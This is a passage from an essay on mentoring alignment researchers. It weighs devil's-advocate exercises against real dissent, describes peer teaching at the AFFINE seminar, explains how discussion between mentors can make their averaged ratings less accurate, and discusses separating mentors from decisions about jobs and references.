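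ARC now works partly on problems with firmer tests. Its researchers look for algorithms that estimate a neural network's average output from its weights, and they can measure whether an algorithm does better than running the network on random inputs. Mentees working on this can quickly find out that an idea fails. Whether success would help align AI is still a conceptual question.

### Meeting people who really disagree

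In Exercise 5, Olah asks researchers to write down the strongest version of a neighbouring school's view, explain why they agree or disagree, and list ways their own community might be wrong, including ones they aren't confident about. This takes an afternoon and addresses the uniformity of a school as well as one mentor's influence. Olah offers no evidence for this exercise. A mentee could easily describe the rival view in their own school's terms, which makes it sound weaker than it is. Someone from the rival school could check for this by trying to pick out the mentee's version from several written by members, as the physicists tried to pick out Collins's answers.

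Arguing a view you don't hold may still be a poor substitute for meeting someone who holds it. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared real dissenters with people assigned to argue the other side. Charlan Nemeth describes this experiment and an earlier one in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the earlier experiment, groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. The participants all favoured a low sum, and the experimenters had scripted the messages they saw from the others. In some groups, one member argued for a high sum and seemed to believe in it. In others, that member used the same arguments, but everyone knew that the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate. People facing the seemingly sincere dissenter thought about both sides, while those facing the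 devil's advocate came up with more thoughts supporting what they already believed.

In the 2001 experiment, groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice of the experimenters typed objections from a script. Afterwards, the participants listed as many solutions as they could. Participants produced more solutions, and more creative ones, only when the accomplice was presented as a real dissenter. A devil's advocate made no significant difference, even when everyone knew that the advocate believed the assigned position.

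This result is awkward for a mentor who asks mentees to disagree. The advocate who was asked to argue a position they already believed used the same words as the real dissenter, yet the request alone seems to have removed the benefit. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part, since they can't hope to change that person's mind. A programme that gave credit for dissent could produce a lot of performed disagreement that nobody takes seriously.

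Nemeth and her colleagues counted thoughts and solutions and judged their quality, but did not measure whether people became better at recognising a sound argument. Other experiments are partly consistent with hers. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three, and found that real differences of opinion did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option. But *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) found that groups persisted less with losing investments when they had both a real disagreement and a devil's advocate. A devil's advocate may help get an existing disagreement discussed.

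A programme could invite a researcher from a rival school to its seminars. Nemeth argues in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a single person who challenges a unanimous majority frees others to think differently, even if the challenger is wrong. Real dissent also causes conflict and dislike, which is one reason groups prefer to have someone play devil's advocate. If the mentor chooses the visitor, they can also pick someone who is easy to refute.

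### Learning from peers at AFFINE

AFFINE, a month-long alignment theory seminar held in 2026, relied mainly on participants teaching each other. The organisers thought there were too few good mentors, and that the usual arrangement discourages the initiative they want from future researchers. They gave the thirty participants an app where people could list topics they were willing to explain. Nineteen mentors, some present for only part of the month, also gave talks, workshops and individual advice.

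Explaining an idea to a peer is a reasonable test of understanding, because someone who has only memorised a phrase will struggle when a newcomer asks what it means. But two people who have memorised the same phrase might not notice that neither understands it. That may be a risk in what the organisers built, which they proudly describe as a "hivemind".

The organisers also report a problem that any programme might run into. They told participants that nobody would judge them on output, but the participants didn't believe it and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers thought it helped to say openly that they wanted ambitious theory, nothing empirical, and nothing that anyone could make much headway on in a month. This presumably reduced the guessing, but it also told participants what kind of work the organisers admired.

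Participants gave AFFINE an average of 9.1 out of 10 for whether they would recommend it, and 8.6 for its effect on how they understood the alignment problem. Refine's participants had also recommended that programme highly, although it failed at its main aim. A large change in someone's understanding could come from thinking freely or from adopting the AFFINE organisers' view that the field lacks adequate concepts. The organisers say they can't measure how freely people thought, and instead cite the number of whiteboards participants filled. The seminar took a month of thirty people's time, and the organisers concluded that the next one should have fewer scheduled activities.

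### Does discussion improve judgment or only agreement?

People who discuss an idea until they agree may have corrected each other's mistakes, or one may have given in. In the TASTE project, discussion brought researchers closer to held-out raters only on judgments they were strongly confident in. Giving in to a partner wouldn't by itself have done that. The experts who rated conceptual arguments for Cooper and colleagues all discussed them together, so it is harder to tell why they converged.

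Using expert panels whose questions later had known answers, Cooke found that how much the experts agreed didn't predict how well the panel performed.

Discussion can make each mentor's ratings more accurate but their average less accurate. Suppose four mentors from different schools give ratings that each correlate 0.5 with true worth and 0.25 with each other. The average of their ratings then correlates 0.76 with true worth. After the mentors talk for a day, each one's correlation with true worth rises to 0.55, but their ratings now correlate 0.7 with each other, and the average's correlation with true worth drops to about 0.62. To make up for the lost independence, each mentor would have to improve to about 0.67.

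Mentors can avoid this loss by writing down their ratings before they talk and keeping them afterwards. The mentee then gets both the average of the independent ratings and the discussion, which may teach them more because it includes the reasons. A programme could check whether discussion helps by planting flaws in some arguments, as in the four-memo test, and comparing how many people catch before and after they talk.

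### Separating teaching from jobs and references

Mentees have some reason to fear disagreeing with a mentor. Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013) describes a laboratory experiment by Ethan Burris in which teams of four students worked on a supply-chain decision. The results indicated that leaders often react badly when someone suggests that their favoured plan has problems.

A programme could let the mentor teach while someone else decides on places, grants and references. The mentor could still praise and criticise, but a mentee who disagreed would have less to lose. In the earlier invented example, approval counted double once a job depended on it, and separating the roles would remove that doubling. Separating them wouldn't make the mentor's judgment more accurate, and mentees who want the mentor to like them could imitate as much as before.

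Whoever makes the decision would also know much less about the mentee. A mentor may have watched someone think for six months, while a committee has only a few documents and a short interview. The committee may therefore be more easily impressed by polish. Some mentors might also give less time to mentees they have no say in hiring.

Central selection can also make a field more uniform. For its summer 2026 intake, MATS moved the early stages of selection from individual mentors to a central process. About 2,200 people applied. An AI model screened out the weakest applications, and the empirical track also used a score from model-graded rubrics, weighted 50% for research skills, 35% for technical skills and 15% for soft skills. Mentors then ranked the remaining applicants. This process gives any one mentor less power over who is considered, but a mentor with unusual taste can no longer pick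 out an applicant whom the rubric undervalues. In the formula for several mentors, a shared screen raises ρ.

Separation is also easy to undermine in a small field, because a funder can phone the mentor. Funders who do could ask for a case where the mentee was right and the mentor was wrong, and for what each had written down before they discussed it. A mentor could invent a small concession to help a favourite, but the notes would be harder to fake.
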